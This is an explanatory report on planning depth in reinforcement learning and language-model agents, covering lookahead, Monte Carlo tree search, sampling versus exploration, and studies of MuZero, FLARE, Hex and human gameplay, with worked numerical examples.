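# Test-time planning depth in capability and safety evaluation

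## What planning depth is and how it differs from sampling and exploration

Planning depth, also called lookahead depth, is the number of future steps that a system simulates and evaluates before it chooses an action. A chess program that scores only the position after its own next move has a depth of one, and a program that also works through the opponent's reply has a depth of two. Game-playing programs, industrial controllers and robots all plan in this way. Language models sometimes do too, by writing out possible moves and their consequences before they answer.

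Researchers disagree about how much planning depth matters. Some think systems succeed at hard tasks because they look far enough ahead, while others think most of the skill comes from training and a shallow search is enough to use it. There is also evidence that deeper search can make decisions worse. The disagreement matters for capability and safety evaluation because a test at one depth may poorly predict behaviour at another. To settle it, experimenters have to separate the effect of planning depth from the effects of several quantities that tend to rise with it.

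### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, treats a task as a Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines such a process by five parts: the states that the decision-maker (the agent) can be in, the actions it can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state.

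The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The rule may involve chance, such as "take B one time in ten". A value function estimates the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a given state onward. A world model predicts the next state and reward after an action. For a game such as Go, programmers can write the world model directly from the rules. In most other settings, the agent has to learn it from experience, and the learned model will contain errors.

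An agent without a world model acts directly from its learned policy or from learned scores for each action, and its planning depth is zero.

A small example illustrates most of the distinctions that follow. An agent chooses once among three actions, each of which gives one reward immediately and another one step later.

| Action | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 |
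| B | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 5 |

### Looking d steps ahead

An agent with a world model can look d steps ahead. It takes each possible first action in turn and simulates d steps, making the best choice it can find at every step after the first. It adds up the rewards along the way, adds the value function's estimate for the state where the simulation stops, and carries the sum back to the first action. Then it takes the first action with the highest sum. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, the score of a first action is

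score = max E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ^(d−1)·r_(d−1) + γ^d·V(s_d) ]

Here r₀ is the reward of the first action, V(s_d) is the estimated value of the state reached after d steps, E is the expected value over any chance outcomes, and the maximum is taken over all choices after the first. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence.

Suppose the agent in the example does not discount and has no value function, so V is zero everywhere. One-step lookahead compares 5, 1 and 2 and takes A, for a total of 5. Two-step lookahead compares 5, 11 and 5 and takes B. The one-step agent is myopic, meaning it ignores what comes after the immediate result.

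The discount factor and the value function can also produce the same change in the agent's choice, or prevent it. B beats A only if 1 + 10γ is more than 5, so an agent with γ below 0.4 takes A however far it looks, because its objective gives the second reward too little weight. If V correctly assigns 10 to the state that follows B, an agent looking one step ahead scores B at 11 and takes it. Efroni and colleagues state the general result that an agent with the exact optimal value function acts optimally by looking a single step ahead. Extra depth can therefore help only where the value function is wrong. With an exact model and a complete search, d steps of lookahead shrink the worst error in the value estimates to at most γ^d of its former size, which is about 35% for γ = 0.9 and ten steps. A partial search over flawed estimates has no such guarantee, and more depth can make the agent's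 choices worse.

A procedure can simulate many steps without doing lookahead in this sense. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes H-step lookahead, which picks the best action at every simulated step, from an m-step rollout, which follows a fixed policy for m steps and adds up the rewards. The two can lead to different decisions. Suppose that after B the agent must make the right second choice to collect the 10, and that its usual policy does so one time in ten. A two-step rollout values B at 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 on average, so the agent takes A. Two-step lookahead assumes the right second choice and values B at 11, so the agent takes B.

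### Tree search and Monte Carlo tree search

An agent's possible futures form a tree. The current state is the root, each action is a branch to a further state, and the states where the simulation stops are the leaves. A full tree search follows every branch down to depth d, scores the leaves with the value function and works back towards the root, giving each state the value of its best branch. In a two-player game the levels alternate between the players, and minimax search gives each state where the opponent moves the value of the branch that is worst for the program.

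A full search tree with K actions at each step has K^h nodes at depth h, in the notation of *Optimized Look-Ahead Tree Policies* (2012). Ten actions and a depth of four give 10,000 leaves, and a fifth step makes it 100,000. Deepening this search by one step therefore also takes about ten times the computation, and if the result improves, the same computation might have done as well on a wider search or on more attempts. Searches that use equal computation can also differ in depth, since a hundred actions at depth two also give 10,000 leaves. Efroni and colleagues note that when the states are few enough to list, dynamic programming (which solves the problem for all states at once and reuses the results) finds the same action with computation that grows only in proportion to the depth.

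For larger problems most modern systems grow only part of the tree. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four phases:

1. Selection. The algorithm walks down from the root through the tree built so far, choosing at each node an action that has done well or that it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a state with untried successors, it adds one or more of them to the tree.
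3. Simulation. From the new state it plays on, often at random, until the task ends or it hits a depth limit. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of versions that use neural networks, calls this phase evaluation, and in programs of that kind a trained network can estimate the value of the new state directly.
4. Backpropagation. The result travels back up the path, and the algorithm updates the averages and visit counts of the nodes on it.

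In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Winands describes one pass through the phases as a full simulation. After a set number of simulations, the program chooses a move for the real game.

The selection phase needs a rule for weighing good actions against rarely tried ones. A common choice is the UCT formula, which *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives as the average result of an action plus a bonus of 2c·√(2 ln n / n_a). Here n counts the visits to the current node, n_a counts the visits to the action, and c is a constant set by the programmer. In the example, with c = 1, the first three simulations try each action once and, run to the end, return 5 for A, 11 for B and 5 for C. The bonus is about 3.0 for all three, so the fourth simulation goes to B, which has the highest average. B's bonus then falls to 2.4 while the other two rise to 3.3. Because the gap between 11 and 5 is wide, the algorithm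 still does not return to A or C until it has run about 190 simulations.

Monte Carlo tree search deliberately grows its tree unevenly. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (2022) describes this growth as asymmetric, with more effort on the parts that look promising so far. A run therefore has no single depth, since one line of play may reach many moves ahead while its neighbour stops after two. *Acceleration in Policy Optimization* (2023) treats the search in AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and MuZero, three game-playing programs from DeepMind, as an approximation to multi-step lookahead. That description is fair as long as the number of simulations isn't mistaken for the number of steps.

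The literature mostly reports simulation counts. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) put AlphaZero at about 10,000 simulations per decision. They ran their own search around a language model trained on board games, and its estimated chess rating rose from 2,988 with 100 simulations to 3,209 with 2,000. This is good evidence that search helps in chess, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploring longer lines of play, considering more alternatives, or getting better averages on the same lines.

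### Breadth, budget, horizon and commitment

Breadth is the number of alternative actions a system considers at a decision point, usually the first one. A search can be deep enough and still fail because it considers too few actions. If the agent in the example keeps only the two actions with the best immediate rewards, it looks two steps ahead along A and C, finds 5 on both, and never examines B.

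*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) treats depth and width as two separate choices that every planning or learning algorithm makes. It measures width by the number of trials (simulated or real paths) that start from one state. Simple reinforcement learning runs one trial of one step, while a Monte Carlo estimate runs a trial to the end of the task. Exhaustive search combines full width with full depth, which is infeasible in any large problem.

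The search budget is the number of simulations or tree nodes that a system may use for one decision. *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) treats it as a variable that runs from zero, where the agent only acts and learns, to infinity, where it enumerates every future before it moves. A system can use a larger budget to search more deeply or more broadly, and it can use more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, in the same two ways. Schultz and colleagues trained a version of their model to write out a search tree as text, varied the tree's depth and breadth, and found that playing strength rose with the average number of tokens each setting used. But a tree four moves wide and one deep has the same four leaves as a tree two wide and two deep, and an evaluator cannot tell from the token count alone which of the two a system has written.

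Task horizon is the number of steps a task takes to complete, regardless of how far ahead the agent plans. Engineers have long distinguished task horizon from planning depth in model predictive control, a method for controlling machinery and robots. *A Unifying Framework* describes a controller that optimises its actions up to a certain depth, carries out the best one, and plans again from the resulting state. A robot can therefore finish a thousand-step task without ever planning more than ten steps ahead, so success on a long task is weak evidence of deep planning.

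Model predictive control also sets how many actions an agent takes before it plans again. Two agents may both plan ten steps ahead, with one replanning after every action and the other only after carrying out all ten. They do equally well if the task ends within those ten steps, the world is predictable, and the model is exact. On a longer task, their results can differ even without surprises, because after one action the first agent can see an eleventh step that the second agent's plan didn't cover, and it may change course. If something unexpected happens at step three, the first agent adjusts while the second continues with a plan that no longer fits. Comparing the two agents tests the effect of replanning, since both always search ten steps deep.

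All of this concerns planning at the moment of decision, called decision-time or online planning. An algorithm can also search in the background to improve a policy for later use, and the resulting agent may then act well without any lookahead.

### Sampling and exploration

Sampling means drawing several independent, complete attempts from the same system and keeping one. It requires no world model and no lookahead within any attempt. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator, or the system itself, picks the attempt to keep.

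Suppose a policy takes B one time in ten and otherwise takes A or C. Ranking N attempts by immediate reward selects B only if every attempt is B, because A and C both give more reward at the first step. The chance of that is 0.1^N, which is 10% for one attempt, 1% for two, and practically zero for ten, so more sampling makes the result worse. Ranking the same attempts by final outcome selects B if it appears at least once. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. An observer who saw only the final choice could easily mistake ranking by outcome for two-step lookahead.

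Repeated sampling works only where someone can check an attempt and then start again. It suits writing a program that must pass a set of tests, but not making a payment that goes out on the first try. *A Unifying Framework* similarly notes that an agent in an irreversible environment gets only one trial from each state, since it cannot go back and try another action. With a world model, the agent can make its attempts in simulation, which turns sampling into a form of planning. In plain Monte Carlo search, for instance, the agent simulates several paths for each first action and compares the average results.

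Exploration is acting in the real environment to gain information. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad survey of the field, describes a trade-off: an agent has to try new actions in new states to do better in the long run, but has to stay with what it knows to collect rewards now. In the example, an agent without a world model that always takes A will never discover the reward of 10. One simple remedy is for the agent to act at random some of the time. If it does so in one episode out of ten, choosing evenly among the three actions, it will take B about once in thirty episodes. After it has seen both rewards and updated its learned scores, it can choose B every time with a planning depth of zero.

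So exploration changes what an agent will know later, while lookahead uses what it already knows. The two also depend on each other. An agent that learns its world model from experience cannot simulate the 10 at any depth if it has never seen what follows B. The survey therefore holds that varied experience matters even more for agents that plan with a learned model than for those that do not.

The word "exploration" can cause confusion because François-Lavet and colleagues, like most writers on tree search, also use it when an algorithm examines a branch that it has rarely visited. This exploration happens within the search, so the agent takes no real action and learns nothing about the world that its model did not already contain.

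### Three places where planning can occur

The first place is an external search program. In one arm of their study, Schultz and colleagues had a separate program run Monte Carlo tree search and call the language model at every node to predict the new position, the legal moves and their values. This setup gives an evaluator full control because the program can limit the depth, breadth or number of simulations and log every node it visits.

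A system can also plan in its reasoning trace, the text that a language model writes before its answer. In the other arm of the study, the model wrote out the whole search tree and then named a move, with no outside program to steer it. The researchers call this internal search, although the tree is visible in the text. In one chess position, the model first gave its highest value to a move to d6. After writing out its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The prompt set the depth and breadth of the tree, and the model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 sampled positions.

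That degree of control came from special training on trees one to three steps deep and two to five moves wide. A general-purpose language model has no comparable setting. An evaluator can ask it to consider five steps ahead, or cap the number of tokens, and then count the steps in the text. Neither instruction guarantees a depth, because the model may spend the same number of tokens on one long line of play, twenty short alternatives or repeated checks of a single step. A numbered list of things to do counts as lookahead only if the model predicts what each step will lead to and weighs the results. A model may also write down a good lookahead and then choose its action on some other basis.

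The third place is a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes an answer. Some networks are designed to do this kind of planning, which researchers call latent. François-Lavet and colleagues describe value iteration networks, which contain a planning module, and TreeQN, which builds a small tree of learned internal states to a depth the designer fixes in advance. An ordinary trained network has no such depth setting, so the evaluator has to infer any planning from the activations, either by training a second model to predict future moves from them or by altering them and checking whether the network's choice changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals. If a network answers B at once, the evaluator cannot tell from the answer alone whether it worked through two steps internally or simply learned that B is the better action.

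## The case that looking further ahead decides success

Some researchers think that a system's skill comes mainly from the search it runs before it acts. They argue that training gives the system only a rough estimate of which states are good, and that lookahead corrects the errors. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) supports this view with two game-playing programs. AlphaZero plays much better when it searches than when it relies on its trained network alone. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also improves greatly when it simulates long continuations of the game before it moves. The paper concludes that the computation done when choosing a move largely determines how well a program plays, and that earlier training "plays a secondary role by comparison".

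This is a claim about search as a whole, and depth is only one part of it. The paper treats one-step lookahead as a step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by improving on a guess. Here the equation defines the optimal value function, and longer lookahead supplies a better starting guess, so much of the benefit could come from the first step. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024) reports results consistent with this from adding lookahead to existing chess engines. Scoring the position after each legal move improved play, and also predicting the opponent's reply improved it more. Looking several steps ahead did somewhat better again but required more computation. Comparing AlphaZero with and without search cannot separate the benefit of the first step from that of greater depth, though later experiments on its successor,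 MuZero, did vary depth separately.

### How depth limits the damage from a bad value estimate

The mathematical argument for depth rests on a bound on how much reward an agent can lose. Suppose the agent has an exact world model, searches every branch to depth h, and plans again after each action. Suppose also that its value function V is wrong by at most ε in any state. The bound follows in four steps.

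1. A backup replaces the estimate for a state with the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted estimate for the state after it. The reward is exact, so only the discounted part carries an error, and discounting multiplies that error by γ. After h−1 backups, the error is at most γ^(h−1)·ε.
2. As Efroni and colleagues note in their work on tree search, h-step lookahead picks the same action as one-step lookahead with a value function that has already gone through h−1 backups. The agent therefore acts as if it looked one step ahead with a smaller error, δ = γ^(h−1)·ε.
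3. When the agent scores an action, it discounts the value of the next state, so the score is wrong by at most γδ. In the worst case it overrates a poor action by γδ and underrates the best one by the same amount. One choice can therefore cost at most 2γδ.
4. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, and a mistake t steps from now counts γ^t as much. The total is at most 2γδ·(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2γδ/(1−γ).

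Putting the value of δ into the last expression gives the classical bound:

loss ≤ 2γ^h·ε / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the agent can lose at most 18 at depth one, 7 at depth ten and 2.4 at depth twenty. With γ = 0.99, the limit falls only from 198 at depth one to 181 at depth ten, and halving it takes 69 extra steps. Extra depth therefore improves the guarantee more slowly in tasks where distant rewards matter more.

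The bound is also a maximum, and an agent's actual loss may be smaller. For example, an agent loses nothing at depth one if its value function is inaccurate but still ranks the actions correctly. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a version of the bound with separate terms for model and search errors.

Deeper lookahead can also reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) studies an agent that knows the rules of its environment but starts with over-optimistic values and corrects them as it acts. The paper proves that, with high probability, the total reward the agent loses over all its episodes stays below a limit proportional to (H−h)/h, where H is the task horizon and h is the lookahead depth. In a 12-step task, this factor is 11 at depth one, 5 at depth two and 1 at depth six. It is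 zero at depth twelve, because the agent can plan to the end of the task and no longer needs the values. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) reports the same trade-off for another family of learning algorithms, in which deeper lookahead requires fewer samples but more computation.

### Search as a substitute for training in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a rhombic board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones then had saved versions of the networks trained on the 9×9 board play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. The same network played substantially better with a larger tree.

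Training could replace this search. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength, and this held down to a tree of a single node. At that rate, a player with a single-node tree would need about 200 times the training compute to match one with 512 nodes. This supports the view that search adds a great deal to a trained network, but it gives little reason to call training secondary.

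Jones's study also does not isolate depth, because it varied the total number of nodes in the search tree. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. The same figure would result if each player drew as many random numbers as it had compute and the highest number won. That contest involves no looking ahead and resembles sampling more than planning. Jones leaves open whether the two results match by coincidence.

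### Depth and skill in human players

Psychologists have long debated whether experts search further ahead than novices or simply recognise good moves. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes this debate in a commentary on the main recent study, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). That study used a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. The game has simple rules but about 10^16 possible positions, so players have room to plan deeply.

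Researchers cannot observe people's planning depth directly, so they inferred it from players' moves. They built a computer model of a player that scores positions by counting patterns of pieces, extends the most promising line of play and drops branches that look poor. The model also leaves out some patterns at random, as people do. The researchers fitted it to each person's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation, the sequence of best moves for both sides in the fitted model's search tree. The model correctly predicted 41% of the moves that were not used to fit it. The squares it examined also correlated with where players looked, with a correlation coefficient of 0.54.

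Thirty participants then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their inferred depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, and they gained 90 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Participants became slightly worse at judging positions, which lowered their ratings by about 7 points. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version, but these players started with poorer judgement and improved that too.

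Depth grows with skill, but in the laboratory better attention contributed at least as much. Stronger players were also better at rebuilding the relevant patterns from memory, and the researchers suggest that sharper perception lets experts assess more positions in the same time and so search further.

In another experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues came closer to changing depth directly by giving thirty participants 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Inferred depth rose with the time allowed, but participants did not play better. According to the fitted model, they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of searching further. This counts against the simple view that more depth produces better moves.

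The depth figures need some caution. In the model, most players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than they reported. The model's search often continues after its choice has settled. When the researchers added a rule that stops the search earlier, the depth estimates fell but still increased with expertise.

### Greedy choice in language-model agents

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. It argues that step-by-step reasoning differs from planning. In its account, a reasoning model scores each possible next action locally, for example by how plausible it looks at that moment, and takes the one with the highest score. The paper calls this a step-wise greedy policy, and it is the same myopic rule that the one-step agent follows in the earlier example.

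They support the account with three propositions about environments in which actions have predictable results. The first is that a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest local score, can do arbitrarily badly. If the score ranks action a above action b, there is an environment in which a leads to no reward and b leads to a reward of M one step later. The greedy agent takes a and ends with zero. Since M can be any size, its loss has no upper limit.

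The second proposition concerns beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial paths with the highest total local scores and drops the rest. In the proof, the agent can choose one good action with a score of 0 or any of a set of decoys with a score of 1, and there is one more decoy than the beam can hold. With a beam of eight paths, for example, there are nine decoys, and the search drops the good action before its reward appears. Even a beam wide enough to keep every path would rank the good one last, because beam search ranks paths by local scores, not by reward.

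According to the third proposition, lookahead solves the problem. An agent that simulates both actions and adds up the true rewards finds M behind b and takes b. Wang and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, but the proof adds two rewards, one for the action and one for the action after it, which this report counts as a planning depth of two. By the definition in the paper's appendix, an agent with a depth of one would count only the first reward. It would see zero for both actions, break the tie by local score, and take a.

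The same appendix proves that any fixed depth shorter than the task can fail too. If each large reward comes one step beyond the agent's view, an agent with depth k can miss (H−1)/(k+1) of them, rounded down, in a task of H steps. In a 13-step task, an agent with depth two can miss four large rewards, and an agent with depth five can miss two. Lookahead therefore prevents this failure only when it reaches the reward that separates the actions.

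The lookahead agent in the propositions also has two advantages over the others, since it sees further ahead and uses the true reward instead of the local score. An agent needs both to succeed in the environment with the decoys. If it looked two steps ahead but added up local scores, it would still choose a decoy. A greedy agent with access to the true reward would see zero for every first action and could only guess.

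A more basic question is whether language models choose by local scores. Wang and colleagues do not assume that the score contains any information about long-run reward, but a trained model's preferences may well do so. An agent with an accurate value function needs only one step of lookahead. A reasoning trace can also include lookahead, as it did in the chess model that Schultz and colleagues trained. The proofs apply to any agent that acts on uninformative local scores, but only experiments can show how closely a particular language model resembles such an agent.

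### FLARE and the knowledge-graph tests

Wang and colleagues propose FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), an algorithm that combines Monte Carlo tree search with a language model. Before each action, it runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each. It chooses which branches to follow with a rule close to the UCT formula, and the language model proposes at most eight actions at each new state. A language model then scores each simulated path as a whole by comparing it with other paths. FLARE takes the initial action whose paths have the highest average score, then plans again from the new state. To save computation, it stores up to 200 scored paths and reuses a score when a new path is similar enough.

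The main tests use knowledge graphs, which are networks of entities such as people and places joined by labelled relations. An agent starts at an entity named in the question and follows relations until it reaches the answer. Questions in the WebQSP benchmark require following one or two relations, and those in CWQ typically require two to four. A third benchmark, GrailQA, has more varied and complex questions. The researchers paired each question with a part of the graph that contains at least one correct path, so no agent could fail for lack of information.

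They compared FLARE with single-step choice, a beam of eight paths, and a simple two-step lookahead. They also tested the first decision with "traps", which are first actions that rank near the top by local score but make the answer unreachable or much further away. The accuracy figures below are averages over four language models and two agent frameworks.

| Strategy | CWQ accuracy | WebQSP accuracy | GrailQA accuracy | Trap chosen at first step | Recovery after first error |
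|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

The comparison between single-step choice and two-step lookahead is the most informative about depth. Both use the same local scores, and the lookahead agent adds the score of a second step. Lookahead cut the trap rate by more than half, even though it lacked the more accurate signal that the propositions assume it has. Accuracy improved less, by five to seven points.

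The trap rates somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the researchers selected as traps only actions that the local score favours, and a single-step agent is bound to do badly on these. Avoiding traps is also an imperfect guide to success, since beam search fell into more traps than single-step choice but still answered more questions on all three benchmarks.

A further test gives better evidence that the first decision matters. When the researchers forced every agent to start with a correct action, the strategies performed equally well, and when they forced them to start with a trap, every strategy failed. Most of the advantage of lookahead in these tasks seems to come from that first decision. However, on GrailQA, in an agent framework called Think-on-Graph, beam search beat two-step lookahead with all four language models.

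### How much of FLARE's gain comes from depth

FLARE looks one step further than the simple lookahead agent, but it also adds tree search, whole-path scoring, a limit on the number of actions and a memory. Wang and colleagues did not vary the depth alone, so their results cannot show what the third step contributes.

Their tests of the other parts suggest that depth may explain little of the difference. With the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, in Think-on-Graph, FLARE averaged 74.9% over the three benchmarks and two-step lookahead averaged 68.4%. When the researchers removed the limit on the number of actions, FLARE fell to 69.5%, losing most of its lead although it still looked three steps ahead. This version recovered fully when it could use about 61,000 tokens, nearly three times as many as the full algorithm. In this setting, how FLARE spread its simulations across actions mattered a great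 deal.

Extra computation alone does not explain the result either. At similar total token budgets, FLARE was more accurate than beam search and two-step lookahead, both of which soon stopped improving as their budgets grew. The researchers read 50 failed attempts for each strategy on each benchmark and found that single-step and beam agents failed mostly because of a bad early choice. Looping and stopping too soon made up a larger share of FLARE's failures.

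The choice of models also limits how far the finding generalizes. Besides the small Llama model, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. None is from the later generation trained to write long reasoning traces before answering. Among the models tested, search could make up for size. Llama 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.1 points.

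The paper does compare FLARE with a trained reasoning policy once, on ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents navigate through text commands. Some plausible actions there make the task impossible to finish. On 200 tasks, an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions succeeded 61.3% of the time, or 66.7% with beam search. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which carried out its whole plan without replanning, reached 73.5%. FLARE reached 77.8%, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning to think before it acts reached 77.4%.

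FLARE and the trained policy differ by less than one task in 200. Wang and colleagues argue that the trained policy partly looks ahead, and that reinforcement learning builds planning into a model's parameters during training. Their result would be the same whether the policy was planning in its reasoning trace or had only learned which actions work.

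## The case that learning does more than search at test time

On ALFWorld, a policy trained with reinforcement learning did as well as FLARE's tree search. That result fits a second view of planning, in which a well-trained system gains little from searching again before it acts, because it has already learned most of what the search would find. The most detailed evidence comes from Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They measured how much each use of search contributed to the performance of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, in eight tasks.

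### How MuZero uses search

MuZero learns its own world model. One network turns recent observations into an internal state, a second predicts the reward and the next internal state after an action, and a third outputs a policy and a value for each state. The program runs Monte Carlo tree search inside this model. Its selection rule resembles the UCT formula but gives extra weight to actions the learned policy rates as more probable, and the search evaluates leaves with the learned value instead of random play.

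At the end of a search, MuZero counts how many simulations began with each action and treats the shares as an improved policy. If 30 of 50 simulations began with B, 15 with A and 5 with C, the improved policy gives B a probability of 60%, A 30% and C 10%.

MuZero trains its policy network to propose the moves that search recommends, without having to search. It also searches to choose moves while gathering training data, so it reaches and learns from better positions than the network would reach alone. Finally, it searches to choose moves after training has ended, and only this last use is test-time planning.

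### What each use contributes

Hamrick and colleagues trained five versions of MuZero. The simplest used one-step lookahead to compute its learning targets and acted directly from the policy network. Others added full search for learning, for gathering data, or for both, and the complete program also searched at test time. They scaled all scores so that an untrained network scores 0 and the complete program scores 100.

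The one-step version reached a median of 46.7% across the eight tasks. Using full search only for learning raised this to 68.5%, and using it only for data raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both raised the median to 90.3%, with no search at test time. Test-time search supplied the remaining 9.7 points. Scores for individual tasks vary much more than the medians suggest.

| Task | Search for learning only | Search for data only | Both, none at test time |
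|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Go on a 9×9 board | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah (running) | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman (a simplified maze game) | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Hero (Atari) | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |
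| Median | 68.5% | 66.7% | 90.3% |

Test-time search was crucial in Acrobot and Go. It tripled the Acrobot score from about 203 to 620, and it raised the share of Go games won against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, from 40% to 72%. In Sokoban, it cut the share of unsolved puzzles from 15% to 3%, a large effect for an evaluator who cares about rare failures, even though the version without it scored 88.1%.

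Planning still matters in these figures, because the gains from training came from earlier search whose results were stored in the network. The comparison favours planning during training over planning at the moment of decision. This agrees with Jones's finding in Hex that extra training can replace search at test time.

The figures also don't give a fixed division of credit between learning and search at test time. Hamrick and colleagues added test-time search only to an agent that had already trained with full search and had little left to gain. None of the five versions combined one-step training with full search at test time, where the benefit might have been larger. The researchers also trained the one-step version's world model to predict one step ahead and the other models to predict five, so part of the gain from 46.7% may come from a better model.

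### Tree depth in training, simulations at test time

The study is best known for finding that shallow trees are often enough. To test this, Hamrick and colleagues capped the search tree's depth at 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, or left it unlimited, while keeping the number of simulations the same. They applied the caps only during training and then scored the policy network without search, so every agent in this comparison had a planning depth of zero at test time.

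The researchers found that a network can learn a good policy from shallow searches. Search depth made little difference in most tasks, and even in Sokoban and Go a cap of two steps gave reasonable results. Deeper trees still helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, and in Go the rank correlation between depth and score was 0.96. Deeper trees hurt performance in Minipacman, where the correlation was −0.88, and the researchers detected no effect in the other three tasks.

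The "reasonable results" in Go are based on comparing each capped agent with the version that trained with full search but did none at test time. That version reached only 55.5% of the complete program's strength, so a network trained on two-step trees can come close to it and still play far worse than MuZero does when it searches.

A related experiment left the depth unlimited but simplified the search. The agent weighed good actions against rarely tried ones only at the first step or first few steps, and sampled moves from its learned policy deeper in the search. This changed results only in Go. The number of simulations in training mattered more. Using more simulations helped the network learn in every task, but in many tasks, learning got worse again when the number became too large. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough to learn well.

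In every task except Go, Hamrick and colleagues varied only the number of simulations at test time, up to 625 per move. The complete program, which used 10 to 50 simulations depending on the task, scored 7.4 points higher than the same agents without search. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than the complete program's. The researchers suggest that errors in the learned model may have built up along the simulated paths. Scores on Acrobot and Sokoban kept improving with more simulations, while scores on Minipacman fell.

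More simulations do not always produce a deeper tree, and no experiment in this study varied how many steps ahead a trained agent looked before acting. Evaluators therefore cannot infer from the result on shallow trees whether a trained agent would do better or worse with greater planning depth.

In one test of whether search can make up for missing training, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and evaluated them on new ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly up to 125 simulations and then lowered them. Searching with an exact simulator helped more, especially for the agents trained on the fewest mazes, but their scores levelled off well below those of an agent trained directly on the new type of maze. Search also depended on sound learned estimates, and performance collapsed when the researchers switched to a breadth-first search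 that ignored the learned policy.

### The effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) gives a partial explanation of why such shallow planning would be enough to learn from. The researchers assembled 155 tasks from Atari games, the Procgen video games and MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. All the tasks are deterministic, meaning that an action always has the same result in the same state. The researchers listed every state that each task can reach, so they could calculate exactly what an action is worth under any policy.

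"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" found that in about two-thirds of the tasks it studied, an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest average total reward, assuming it plays at random from the next step on. Random play usually does badly, so these averages are often far below what the agent could earn by playing well. The agent still chooses correctly because the best action has the highest average.

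The remaining tasks need some lookahead before random play takes over. The researchers' algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy or GORP, builds up a solution one step at a time:

1. From the current step, it tries every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence it plays at random until the task ends. It does this m times and averages the total reward.
3. It fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step.

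In a task with A actions and T steps, GORP needs T²·A^k·m steps of experience. Since m can be written as A^(log_A m), this equals T²·A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon H is the exponent in that expression for the best choice of k:

H = min over k of [ k + log_A(m_k) ]

Here m_k is the smallest number of random playouts with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. In the worst case, a learning algorithm must try about half of all A^T complete sequences. The effective horizon H replaces T in that exponent, so a task with a small H is far easier to learn than its length suggests.

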